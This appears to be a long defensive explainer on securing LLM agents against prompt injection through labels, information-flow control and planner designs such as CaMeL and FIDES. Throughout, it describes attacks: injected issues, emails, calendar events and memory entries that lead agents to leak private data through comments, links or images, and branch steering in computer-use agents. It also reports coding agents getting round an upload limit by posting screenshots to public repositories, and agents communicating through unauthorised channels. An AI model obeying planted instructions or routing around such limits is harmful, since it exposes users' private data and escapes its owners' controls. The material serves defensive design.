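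Approving tools one at a time therefore misses the danger of combining them. A 2026 post by the Model Context Protocol project describes risk as a property of the session. Its example is an attack that combined a calendar server with a tool for running code, using an injection in the description of a calendar event. A security team could reasonably have approved each tool separately.

A session here means one run of an agent with a continuous context. Earlier text stays in that context, so the order in which the agent reads a private file and a hostile issue doesn't matter.

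With two agents, even a session is too small a unit to check for the trifecta. Suppose the company stops its triage agent from reading the private repository or posting comments. The triage agent still reads strangers' issues, while the coding agent has private code and a network connection but never opens an issue. Neither agent has all three legs of the trifecta, but the triage agent's request for a fix can carry a stranger's text to the coding agent. The company therefore has to count the legs across all the agents that a stranger's text can reach.

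Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of the three properties in a session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. It also widens the third property to include changing the state of a system, which matters for the coding agent because a back door does damage without revealing any secret. The rule still allows an agent to read untrusted text and make changes if it has no access to private data or sensitive systems. The company should therefore treat its product's code as a sensitive system, even though all of it is public.

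According to AgentWiki, an attack on the coding tool Cline began with an injection in an issue's title, which took over a triage bot. The attacker then stole the credentials for publishing Cline's packages, and a malicious version was released.

### Pairing sources with sinks

A designer can look for dangerous pairs instead of counting properties. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls this source-sink analysis. An attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. This definition of "source" is narrower than the table's because it excludes a private repository that the attacker wants to read but cannot write to.

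OpenAI's example is an injection reported in 2025 and written as an ordinary work email about a restructuring. It contained instructions for the user's assistant to find an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked in half of the tests in which the user asked for detailed research on that day's emails. OpenAI says that filters on incoming text usually miss such attacks, because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. A control on the sink avoids that judgement. In ChatGPT, software tries to detect when a request would send something from the conversation to a third party. When it detects one, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request.

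In the worked case, posting a public comment in response to a public issue is ordinary triage. It becomes dangerous once the private repository's contents are in the same context. Running a shell command in response to a public issue is dangerous even without private data, because the command could alter the product or attack another system. The trifecta is quicker to check, but it covers only data theft, so it would miss the danger from the shell command.

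### Removing one leg

The company could first remove the untrusted content. The lockdown mode in GitHub's MCP server hides anything in a public repository written by people without push access (the right to change its code). This would keep the hostile issue from reaching the model, but it would also block most of the bug reports that the triage agent is there to handle. The restriction suits the coding agent better, and GitHub Next recommends that agents for reviewing and refactoring code see only merged content. But GitHub's filters apply to content fetched from GitHub, so the company would need a separate control on requests from the triage agent.

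Removing the private data has a smaller drawback. Invariant Labs proposes a rule that lets an agent use only one repository per session. After reading a public issue, the triage agent could not open the private repository, so an injection could not make it leak that repository's contents. But the agent also could not check whether the team had already fixed the bug in unreleased code. Invariant Labs offers software to enforce the rule, though an access token limited to one repository would do much the same, less flexibly. Neither covers the coding agent, which starts its own session and may have its own token.

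The last option is to stop data from leaving. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, considers this the easiest leg of the trifecta to restrict without making the agent much less useful. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that in GitHub Agentic Workflows, the agent can read from GitHub directly, but its writes wait in a buffer until it has finished. Ordinary software then checks the writes against the kinds and number that the workflow allows, such as three pull requests per run. It also removes secrets and can remove web addresses. GitHub separately blocks keys and other credentials in actions that agents take on public repositories through its MCP server.

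These checks limit spam and stop some leaks, but the GitLost attack worked on a workflow that was allowed to post comments, and a private README may contain nothing that looks like a credential. To reliably prevent such leaks, the company would have to stop the triage agent from posting publicly once it has read the private repository, or have someone review each comment. The agent could still draft replies for staff. An injected issue could still produce a bad request to the coding agent, so this change protects the private code more than the product.

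There is some evidence that a good enough defence inside the agent could make such cuts unnecessary. In August 2026, Anthropic published Trajectory Labs' test of Claude Code's auto mode, which decides whether to allow an action without asking the user. None of 720 injection attempts, based on 72 scenarios, succeeded against three recent Claude models. One of the product's developers suggested "defeating the lethal trifecta" as a title for the announcement. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that auto mode could catch a malicious package disguised as a normal step in setting up a project.

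The absence of successes in 720 attempts is also consistent with a small true success rate. Even if all the attempts had been independent, a true rate of 0.4% would have produced no successes about one time in 20. Attempts that share a scenario are not independent, so the uncertainty is larger. The result is a good reason to choose such an agent, but a company with valuable private code would still be wise to remove a leg where it can do so easily.

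### Channels that designers overlook

An inventory that starts from the agent's tools will miss channels that nobody set up for communication. Links are the best-known example. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that requesting a web page sends its full address to the site, which usually logs it. An attacker can use an injection to instruct the agent to include private data in the address, then read that data in the log. The user may not need to click anything, because software often loads images and previews automatically.

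A list of approved sites gives only partial protection, since many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere. OpenAI instead lets its agents load an address automatically only if an independent crawler has already found that exact address on the public web. Willison records two cases in which an attacker could get data out through a destination that looked safe. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, could contact only listed domains, but the list included Anthropic's own service, so an attacker could have the agent upload files to the attacker's account there. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval, and because those emails could contain external images, opening an email could send data to an attacker. In the worked case, the triage agent's draft replies would have the same weakness if the program that displays them loads external images.

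Support tickets can be both sources and sinks. AgentWiki describes an attack involving the database service Supabase, in which an agent had privileged database access and could read and write in customers' support tickets. A customer could plant an instruction in a ticket and read the answer there. The agent violated no database permissions. GitHub issues can return data to an attacker in the same way, through their comments.

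Shared files, caches and logs connect components that look separate on a diagram. GitHub warns that, by default, everything in one of its automated jobs runs in the same trust domain. A prompt-injected agent with a shell could therefore find credentials in configuration files or workflow logs. Logs can also carry instructions, because an agent that the company asks to investigate a failed build will read whatever the program printed, which may include text from a stranger's issue. A cache can carry such text from one session into the next, which would bypass the rule of one repository per session. Files that an agent loads every time it starts are even more dangerous, as the AgentWorm experiments showed.

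Agents can also create new sinks after the channels have been mapped. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports a leak that involved no attacker. Developers at more than 300 organisations had asked coding agents to prove that user interface changes worked. GitHub accepts image uploads for pull requests only through a browser, and the agents worked from the command line. Some got round this by posting their screenshots in public repositories, often ones they had created themselves. The security firm Glow Labs found that 93% of the images were in repositories under employees' own usernames, which a company's security team does not normally monitor. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings.

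The coding agent's list of sinks should therefore include the power to create a repository, as well as the repositories it already uses. Even a careful list may be incomplete. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that agents in its internal evaluations communicated through unauthorised channels. The company in the worked case can compare its map with records of what the agents did. GitHub's workflows log network traffic at the firewall, requests to the model at a proxy, and tool calls at the MCP gateway. If a destination in those logs is missing from the map, the company needs to assign it an owner or block it.

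### The flows to forbid

For the original GitHub attack, Microsoft proposes a policy that stops an agent from posting publicly once its context contains both untrusted text and private data. This policy would have blocked the attack, and it lets the agent work uninterrupted on only public or only private repositories. It would not have stopped the screenshot leaks if the agents had read only trusted text, so the company needs a stricter rule for private data.

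Some of the rules will need exceptions, such as a maintainer's decision to publish a fix from the private repository, and software can enforce them only if labels record where each piece of data came from. The company should forbid these five flows:

1. Contents of the private repository to any place that outsiders can read, including comments, pull requests, new repositories and web addresses.
2. Free text from public issues to the coding agent, directly or through the triage agent's request, because the coding agent can run commands.
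3. Code written in response to a public issue to a released product, unless a maintainer has reviewed it.
4. Credentials to either agent's context, or to any file or log that the agents can read.
5. Text from outsiders to anything that a later session will treat as trusted, such as standing instructions, skills or a shared cache.

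## Labelling data and tracking labels through a language model

Recording where a file came from is easy, but it is hard to do the same for a sentence that a model wrote after reading ten files. Information-flow control handles both cases with labels and a single operation for combining them.

### Order and join

In Denning's lattice, A ⊑ B means that data labelled A may flow to a place labelled B. The simplest scheme for confidentiality has public ⊑ secret, and the simplest for integrity has trusted ⊑ untrusted. The stricter label is higher in both schemes, so "untrusted" is at the top even though people usually say that untrusted data has low integrity.

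The join of labels A and B, written A ⊔ B, is the lowest label at or above both. Anything made from data labelled A and data labelled B gets this label. Public joined with secret gives secret, and trusted joined with untrusted gives untrusted. Costa and colleagues give each piece of data one label for secrecy and one for trust, and join the two kinds separately. Combining trusted, secret data with untrusted, public data therefore gives a result that is untrusted and secret, though neither source was both. These are two of the three parts of the lethal trifecta, and a policy engine can detect both from the result's labels.

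A confidentiality label can be more specific than "secret" by listing who may read the data. A shorter list is stricter. The join of two lists is their intersection, because a reader of the combined text needs permission for both parts. Similarly, an integrity label can list everyone who could have written the data. Here a longer list is stricter, and the join is the union, because anyone on either list may have contributed. Suppose A, B and C can read and write one document, and B, C and D can read and write another. A text that draws on both has two permitted readers, B and C, and four possible writers.

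Microsoft illustrates reader lists with an example in which Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One is from Priya and previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it cannot reply to Marco without asking Alex first. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the label would be {Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could reply to Marco without asking.

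Even with no attacker involved, the agent could make the ordinary mistake of answering Marco's question with Priya's numbers in an effort to help. The label {Alex} prevents this, but it also excludes Priya, so the agent cannot even thank her for the figures she sent.

### Labels in the worked case

Microsoft worked with GitHub to add labels to the results that GitHub's MCP server returns. The server labels files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. The company with the triage agent could refine these labels, for example by trusting code that a maintainer has merged.

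| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Public issue | Untrusted | Anyone |
| Merged code in the public repository | Trusted | Anyone |
| Private repository | Trusted | Staff |
| Package documentation | Untrusted | Anyone |
| Request for a fix, after reading only the issue | Untrusted | Anyone |
| Request for a fix, after also searching the private repository | Untrusted | Staff |

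The request for a fix appears twice because its label depends on what the triage agent has read. The software therefore has to work out the label during the run.

### The labelled planning loop

Costa and colleagues do this by adding labels to the agent loop. Each pass through their loop works as follows:

1. The planner receives the latest message with its label. It adds the message to the history and joins the message's label to a running label for the whole history. The user's request and the system message normally start at the bottom of the order, as trusted and public.
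2. If the planner queries the model, the model's response gets the join of the history's label and the label of the tool descriptions.
3. If the planner requests a tool call, the choice of tool has a label, and so does each argument. The policy engine checks these labels before anything runs, and the loop aborts if the check fails.
4. If the check succeeds, the tool runs. Its result gets the join of the call's label, the arguments' labels, and the labels of all stored data that the tool may have read.
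5. All stored data that the tool may have written gets the same label as the result.
6. If the planner finishes, the reply goes to the user with its label attached.

The check in step 3 can enforce two basic policies. The first allows a consequential action only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. The second allows a message to be sent only if everyone who can read the channel is on the reader list of the message's contents.

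Suppose an engineer asks the triage agent to answer a new issue. The first call, to fetch the issue, is trusted and public because it depends only on the engineer's request. The result is untrusted because the tool reads a stranger's text. From then on the history is untrusted, and so is every tool call that the model requests. The first policy then blocks any request the agent tries to send to the coding agent.

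Step 4 counts what a tool *may* have read, even when the tool returns nothing. If a search of the private repository finds no matches, that result is still for staff only, because it reveals that nobody has started on a fix. Step 5 covers the shared cache. If the agent saves part of an issue there and the cache stores the label with the text, the saved text stays untrusted, and so does anything a later session derives from it.

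### Why the whole context counts

In ordinary code, tracking software can identify which values an instruction uses. If a program adds a price and a tax, the total depends on those two numbers and not on the customer's address. A language model has no such instructions to inspect, and any part of the prompt may affect the result.

Checking for copied text is not enough to track labels through a language model. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that normally passes search results to a tool for running code. A poisoned result describes a new "compliance" procedure, and the agent sends its material to an attacker's server instead. The poisoned result determined which tool the agent called, although the material sent need not contain any of its text.

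*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, describes label propagation through language models as an open problem. It concludes that, for now, a system can only assume that the output carries the labels of all the inputs. This assumption is safe for the data itself, but an observer may still infer something from the order of the tool calls.

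### Label creep in five calls

The drawbacks of this assumption grow with every call. Suppose the engineer is on the security team and asks the triage agent to work through the day's issues in one session.

| Tool call | Label of the result | Label of the context | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the merged contribution guide | Trusted, anyone | Trusted, anyone | No new limits |
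| 2. Read the first issue | Untrusted, anyone | Untrusted, anyone | Send work to the coding agent |
| 3. Search the private repository | Trusted, staff | Untrusted, staff | Post a public comment |
| 4. Open a report on an unfixed vulnerability | Trusted, security team | Untrusted, security team | Post in the staff chat |
| 5. Check the engineer's calendar | Trusted, engineer | Untrusted, engineer | Write to anyone but the engineer |

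In the next issue, someone asks where to find the installation instructions. The answer is a link in the contribution guide, but the agent cannot post it. After five reasonable calls, the agent can do almost nothing useful. The engineer will stay on the reader list, because the agent reads with the engineer's permissions and so the engineer can read everything in the context. But the list will not grow again, because a join never moves the label down the order.

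The block is justified because the first issue might have contained an instruction to slip details of any vulnerability into later replies, and the software cannot detect whether the model is following it. Starting a new session for each issue would prevent labels from building up between issues, much as restarting a program does under Biba's policy, but it would not help when answering an issue requires searching the private repository.

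Costa and colleagues can label each field of a tool result separately, so that an email's date is trusted and its body is not. But if the model reads the whole email, its output takes the join of all the fields' labels and is therefore untrusted. Separate labels are most useful when the planner hides the untrusted fields from the model, which Costa and colleagues' planner does by storing them in variables.

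### Dropping the labels of unused inputs

Another remedy is to find out which inputs the model used and drop the labels of the rest. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that looks up New York's population. A trusted page gives about 8.4 million and an untrusted page around 8 million. The agent answers "approximately 8.4 million", which needs only the trusted page, but the default rule marks the answer as untrusted.

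In this method, the model first answers with all the documents in its context. The software then tries more permissive labels. For each one, it removes the documents with stricter labels and measures how probable the original answer is given the remaining documents. The label qualifies if the answer is nearly as probable as before, within a set tolerance. The model then writes a new answer from the remaining documents alone, and the system returns it instead of the original.

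The last step makes the method safe because the model does not see the removed documents when it writes the final answer. The software may misjudge which documents mattered, and an injection may even cause it to. This can make the answer worse, but it cannot put a stranger's words into text labelled as trusted. A very small implicit flow, in Denning's sense, remains because the removed documents had some effect on the decision to remove them.

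On 64 synthetic questions, each with 14 separately labelled documents, the method found exactly the right labels 86% of the time. Asking the model which documents it had used worked at most 13% of the time. Pairs of real and fake news articles were harder. When the context contained all the necessary articles, the method found 57% of the possible improvements with the smaller of two Llama 2 models and 39% with the larger. In a test with agents, the method gave a more permissive label than the baseline in more than 85% of cases, but the test had only 40 handwritten conversations, and a better label was possible in only 20.

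The method is also very sensitive to the tolerance, and it always needs extra model calls. When many labels have no order among themselves, the number of calls can grow exponentially with the number of documents.

It also cannot remove a label when the answer depends on the labelled data. A better label was possible for only 647 of the 3,465 news questions. The triage agent faces a similar limit, because the stranger's issue is usually what it has to answer.

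### Measuring how much information flows

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring influence in bits instead of testing whether it exists. In its example, a hiring agent reads a CV with a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000, and the agent obeys. Under the paper's measure, Geometric Information Flow (GIF), 82 bits flow into the recommendation from the injected instruction, 27 from the employer's system prompt and 16 from the rest of the text. A policy could treat this as a violation because the applicant's text influenced the decision more than the hiring criteria did.

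A model converts each token into a vector of numbers before processing it. GIF considers what would happen if somebody added a little random noise to the vectors of one passage, and asks how much the next token would reveal about that noise. In information theory this quantity is the mutual information between the noise and the token, and it is zero if the two are independent. Computing it exactly would take too long, so Štorek and colleagues use an approximation:

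GIF = ½ Σ log(1 + τλᵢ)

Here τ is the variance of the noise, and each λᵢ measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to noise in one direction. Štorek and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that the true flow is at most this figure plus an error that shrinks faster than τ. The guarantee covers only tiny changes to the existing prompt. It does not cover replacing one CV with another, which is what an attacker can do.

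This limitation causes trouble when the model is confident. If the model gives its chosen token a probability of p, the response to small changes shrinks in proportion to 1 − p. An injection that makes the agent certain of the wrong decision may therefore produce almost no measured flow. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-8B left less than 1% of the probability to other tokens in one of every five outputs. The paper also tested how well GIF ranked inputs that the output used above inputs that it did not, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. For the most confident fifth of outputs, GIF scored between 63 and 75 on four models.

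GIF also needs access to the model's internals, although a much smaller open model can often replace a closed one. Somebody still has to decide how much flow is too much. Štorek and colleagues give the highest-scoring passages to another language model, which allows or denies the action. Given these passages, the small Qwen 3 8B matched or beat GPT-5.5 as a judge at less than one eightieth of the cost. GIF is therefore a good aid to detection, but the final decision again depends on a model's judgement.

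### Reading the model's attention

Xu and colleagues' own tool, Sightline, uses attention, the mechanism by which a transformer model moves information from one token to later ones. They proved that if no chain of attention leads from an input to the output, small changes to the input cannot affect the output. In practice, a model attends at least a little to everything, and even weak attention can pass on information that decides the output. Sightline therefore uses a classifier, trained on labelled examples, to predict which inputs affected the output. They set the classifier's threshold so that, on average, it misses no more than a chosen share of the real flows.

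The first test of Sightline used prompts from open-source programs. With a target of missing 1% of real flows, Sightline removed 44–66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. The gain was smaller than those percentages suggest, because only 12–14% of the inputs were unnecessary.

They also tested Sightline on AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures how well tool-using agents complete tasks and resist prompt injection. With a target of missing 5% of flows, Sightline removed half of the label creep in 120 steps from runs of a Qwen3-8B agent under attack. A policy that blocked consequential calls with untrusted labels still stopped all 34 of the attackers' calls. Sightline adds about 2% to the time the model takes to generate its output.

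The miss rate holds only if new inputs resemble those used to set the threshold. Attackers choose their wording deliberately, so a tool that misses 5% of flows on average could miss nearly every flow from one well-chosen phrase. A miss also has worse consequences than in Siddiqui and colleagues' method, because Sightline keeps the original answer and drops the label, so an answer influenced by a stranger is passed on as trusted. The triage agent could reasonably use Sightline to decide whether a draft may go to the staff chat, but not whether a request may reach the coding agent.

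### Tracing influence after the fact

Cai and colleagues' system, NeuroTaint, analyses the agent's logs after a run. For each consequential call, it looks for outside text that may have contributed, checking first for exact copies, then for partial copies, then for passages with similar meaning. If it finds none, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call if neutral text had replaced the suspect source. It also saves labels with stored text, so it can connect a document from one session to a report from a later one.

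Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios on 20 agent frameworks. Outside text influenced the call in 200 of the scenarios. NeuroTaint missed 13 of these and raised 16 false alarms, while Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, missed 92 and raised 106. The false alarms come mostly from conservative labelling, which assumes influence wherever it is possible. The misses are more surprising. Forty of them came from four frameworks on which FIDES flagged nothing, so they may reflect how the researchers connected it to those frameworks. Others came from text that crossed between sessions, where FIDES had not kept the labels.

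NeuroTaint cannot prevent a harmful flow, because it finds the flow only after the agent has sent the email. Most of the flows it missed involved text that agents had paraphrased several times, and agents also paraphrase when they pass messages to one another. The model that answers its "what if" question also reads the attacker's text, so an injection might mislead it. The company could still use such a tool to trace how a stranger's words reached a release and to find channels missing from its map.

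### Who assigns the first labels

All these methods start from labels that somebody has already assigned. Siddiqui and colleagues assume that the input labels are "given and correct", and Štorek and colleagues assign theirs by heuristics. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes labels in the trusted computing base, the components that must work correctly for the system to be secure.

Some labels already exist. Company mail servers mark messages from outside, and document systems record who may open a file. A tool's maker can label the tool's results, as GitHub does. If the maker doesn't, the company using the tool can put a gateway in front of it to add labels, or use cautious defaults, such as treating everything from the open web as untrusted.

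A label that is too lenient is harder to notice than one that is too strict, which blocks useful work and will probably draw complaints. With a lenient label, the policy engine allows calls it should block, and everything derived from the data gets the same wrong label. GitHub's rule that private repositories are trusted can cause this error. If an employee copies a customer's bug report into the private repository, an instruction hidden in the report is labelled trusted, and the coding agent may act on it.

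The default label for the user's own messages has the same weakness. If an engineer pastes a stranger's error log into a request, the software labels the log as trusted, and if the engineer mentions an unannounced release date, it labels the date as public.

Stored text is particularly likely to get the wrong label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's macOS app in which a web page or document planted instructions in the app's long-term memory. The app then sent all the user's later conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose address contained their text. The memory was presumably meant to hold the user's own preferences, so a label based on where the text was stored would have marked the attacker's instructions as trusted.

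As with A2A's signed agent cards, a digital signature on a package's documentation shows who published it but not whether it is safe. A company may decide to trust the publisher for a particular purpose, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends that authentication never confer trust automatically.

Siddiqui and colleagues suggest giving unlabelled documents the strictest label. This is safe, but one call that reads an unlabelled file would then move the triage agent to the last row of the label creep table. To keep the agent useful, the company has to label its data tool by tool, and separate the customers' reports in its private repository from the code its own staff wrote.

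## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans

Several designs limit label creep by letting an agent use untrusted text without showing it to the planning model, which chooses the tool calls.

For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague, Dana, on Slack. One email comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to forward the user's mail to an outside address. In an ordinary agent, the model that reads this instruction also decides what to send and to whom.

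### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the design assumes that a prompt injection may take it over at any time. An ordinary software controller runs the tools and moves data between the models. It stores untrusted text in variables and gives the privileged model only the variables' names.

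The email request would then run as follows:

1. The privileged model requests the three latest emails. The controller fetches them and stores them as $VAR1.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the emails to the quarantined model and stores its reply as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model requests a message to Dana containing $VAR2. The controller fills in the summary and sends it.

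The quarantined model may follow the attacker's instruction, but it has no tool for forwarding mail, and the privileged model, which has the tool, never receives the instruction. The attacker can still make the summary false or empty, or plant a new injection in it for Dana's own agent to read. Willison therefore warned against feeding the quarantined model's output to any model with tools, unless the output is an answer that software can check against a fixed list of categories.

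Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and more awkward to use. A single programming mistake that shows untrusted text to the privileged model would also undo the protection.

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out a further flaw. In their example, a user asks an agent to send Bob a document he requested at the last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to extract the address, and an injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The agent then sends the document to the attacker while still following its plan. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, accepted the criticism and welcomed the system that Debenedetti and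 colleagues had built to fix the flaw.

### A program written before the data arrives

That system, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), keeps the two models but has the privileged one write the entire plan in advance, as a program in a restricted form of Python. The model writes it from the user's request and the tool descriptions, before any tool has returned data. For the email request, the program could be this short:

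```
emails = read_emails(3)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these emails", emails)
send_message(to="Dana", text=summary)
```

An interpreter then runs the program. The attacker's email arrives when the first line runs, and by then the other two lines already exist. The email can change what the summary contains, but it cannot add a line that forwards the user's mail.

To deal with the problem of Bob's address, the interpreter also tracks data using "capabilities" attached to each value, which record where the value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). The summary inherits the capabilities of the emails. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its arguments and their capabilities, then allows or denies the call. Bob's address would count as untrusted because it came from the notes, so a policy could block the email or ask the user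 to confirm the address.

This tracking is more precise than labelling a model's whole context because the interpreter can follow which variables each line uses. If one line reads a secret file, an unrelated line can still post a public message. Only the quarantined model's answers are still labelled imprecisely, because each answer has to inherit the labels of everything the model was given.

CaMeL still needs somebody to write a sensible policy for each tool. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives an example policy that requires an email's subject and body to be trusted but accepts an address extracted from untrusted text. This is reasonable for a reminder with fixed wording, which does little harm if it reaches the wrong person, but it would be a poor rule for an agent that sends confidential attachments.

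*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Garby and colleagues found implicit flows that the interpreter's tracking also misses, particularly through skipped assignments, as in Denning's example. Better tracking could fix this without changing the overall design.

Writing the plan first also lets software check it before anything happens. CaMeL, however, checks each call only when the program reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a security team whose policy requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan omits the approval, CaMeL may run a long analysis of the alert before it blocks the disconnection. Their extension, CaMeLoT, converts the program into a model of its possible paths and searches them for violations. If it finds one, it returns that path to the planning model, which can add the missing approval.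 CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about a whole run, such as that the agent must close every ticket it opens. It treats loops cautiously, so it may reject some safe programs.

CaMeL protects only the agent that runs it. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents, and the first included a summary of untrusted data in its instructions to the second. The second agent's planning model treated the summary as part of its user's request, and an injection in the summary led the agent to email private data to an outsider. The triage agent's request for a fix would create the same risk for the coding agent.

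### Hiding only what would raise the label

CaMeL hides every tool result from the planning model, even harmless ones. FIDES, a planner by Costa and colleagues, hides only results that would restrict what the agent can do next. It works step by step, as in the labelled planning loop, and compares the label of each field in a tool result with the context's label. If the field would raise the context's label, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Otherwise, the model sees the field itself.

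FIDES would handle the email request like this:

1. The context starts as trusted and public. The model calls the email tool.
2. The tool returns three emails. Their dates are trusted, so the model can read them. Their subjects and bodies are untrusted, so the model receives names such as #read_emails_0.body. The context stays trusted.
3. The model asks a quarantined model to summarise the hidden text. FIDES stores the summary in a new variable, #query_llm_0, and labels it untrusted.
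4. The model calls the messaging tool, with Dana as the recipient and #query_llm_0 as the text. FIDES substitutes the summary just before the call.

The decision to send the message and the choice of recipient are trusted, but the text is not. A policy can allow this combination and still block any message whose recipient came from an email. The basic planner could not benefit from such a policy because it gives a tool call and all its arguments the same label.

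The model can also open a variable with a tool called "inspect", which puts the contents in the context and raises the context's label for the rest of the run. Inspecting a variable does no harm if the agent only has to answer the user, but opening an email too early can block the action the user wanted. Once the context is untrusted, FIDES stops hiding untrusted text because hiding it would no longer help.

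For the company's triage agent, FIDES could show the planning model an issue's number and date while hiding its title and body. The agent could then use the hidden text to search the documentation, have the quarantined model draft an answer, and post it, without the planning model reading any text from the stranger who opened the issue. If the search also covered the private repository, the draft would be for staff only, and the policy engine would still have to stop the agent from posting it.

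### When the steps depend on the data

The email request needs the same three steps whatever the emails contain. Costa and colleagues call such a task data-independent. Let D be the set of possible states of the stored data, and let T(d) be the set of action sequences that complete the task when the data is in state d, ignoring queries to the model. The task is data-independent if some sequence belongs to T(d) for every d in D:

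⋂ T(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D

A task is data-dependent if no single sequence of actions works for every state. For example, a user may ask an agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. Whether the agent should create an event depends on what the emails say.

Costa and colleagues classify 20 of the 97 user tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark as data-dependent. These include 7 of the 16 banking tasks and 9 of the 21 Slack tasks, but few of the office and travel tasks. Of the 77 data-independent tasks, 26 only require passing data from one tool to another, and the other 51 also need a quarantined model to read something.

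Data-dependent tasks create a conflict between usefulness and security. The planning model must read the data to determine the next step, but reading it may let an attacker choose that step.

CaMeL can handle the meeting request with a program that asks the quarantined model whether there is a request and creates an event only if the answer is yes. This works when the planning model can foresee every course of action. It fails for "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app", because the list itself determines which tools the agent needs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a fundamental limitation of both CaMeL and FIDES. Another problem is that the user has asked the agent to follow instructions in the data, so an item that an attacker added to a shared list would be hard to tell apart from a colleague's.

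Even without an attacker, committing to a plan too soon causes mistakes. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran systems of CaMeL agents on two benchmarks, and most of the failures occurred because the agents had fixed their plans before seeing any data. In some tasks about industrial equipment, one agent couldn't find data for the requested period and returned data for a nearby one. The agent above it used those figures because its program didn't check which period they covered. The researchers also had to add a description of each tool's output format, which a planning model needs in order to write code that processes the results.

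Foerster and colleagues tested how much agents that operate a computer through its screen can plan in advance. These agents normally look at the screen after every click. In the tested design, the planning model never sees the screen and writes a program that covers the situations it expects, such as a cookie banner or a failed login. At each point, a quarantined model looks at the screen and the program selects a prepared branch. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and about half of their steps never ran. CaMeL's AgentDojo programs averaged 5 tool calls and 4 branches. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, the agents retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models that could watch the screen.

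The attacker cannot add steps to such a program but can influence which of its branches runs. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advert contained a fake cookie banner. The program had a branch for closing cookie banners, so the agent clicked on the advert and went to the attacker's website. Policies on tool calls help little here because a click at a pair of screen coordinates has no fixed meaning, whereas an email tool has a recipient that a policy can check.

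### How much a restricted answer can carry

FIDES gives the planning model limited information about hidden data without showing it the data. For the meeting request, the planning model queries the quarantined model to check whether any of the emails proposes a meeting, and accepts only "true" or "false". Constrained decoding, which prevents a model from generating tokens that don't fit a given format, can enforce this. The planning model then inspects the answer. If it is "true", a second query extracts the meeting details into a variable, and the calendar tool receives them without the planning model reading them.

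The answer is still untrusted, because the attacker may have written the email it is based on. Costa and colleagues therefore add the answer's type to its label. A policy can then allow a decision to depend on an untrusted true-or-false value but not on untrusted text. This is a limited form of endorsement, which means deliberately treating untrusted data as trusted for a stated use.

The reason for making the exception is that a restricted answer has little room for an instruction. An answer chosen from n options carries at most log₂ n bits of information:

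| Permitted answer | Options | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of eight product components | 8 | 3 bits |
| A date in a given year | 365 | About 8.5 bits |
| Free text | Unlimited | No fixed limit |

These limits hold whatever the attacker writes, unlike GIF's estimate of how strongly a passage influenced an answer. They require a format with no free-text fields. A form with a date, a category and a "comments" box has no fixed limit, even though it is structured.

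The limits also apply to each answer separately, so a planning model that asks k questions with n possible answers each can receive up to k × log₂ n bits. Thirty-eight yes-or-no answers are enough to spell out any eight-letter word. If the planning model asked for an email address one character at a time from a menu of 32, each answer would carry only 5 bits, but 20 answers could give it a 20-character address that the attacker chose.

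FIDES's labels do not record how much information accumulates over several restricted answers. The join of two types is the least type that covers both, so combining two true-or-false answers gives the type "true or false" again, even though together they carry two bits. A policy that accepts one such answer will therefore also accept any number of them. A designer who relies on restricted answers should also limit their number, preferably for each source and across sessions.

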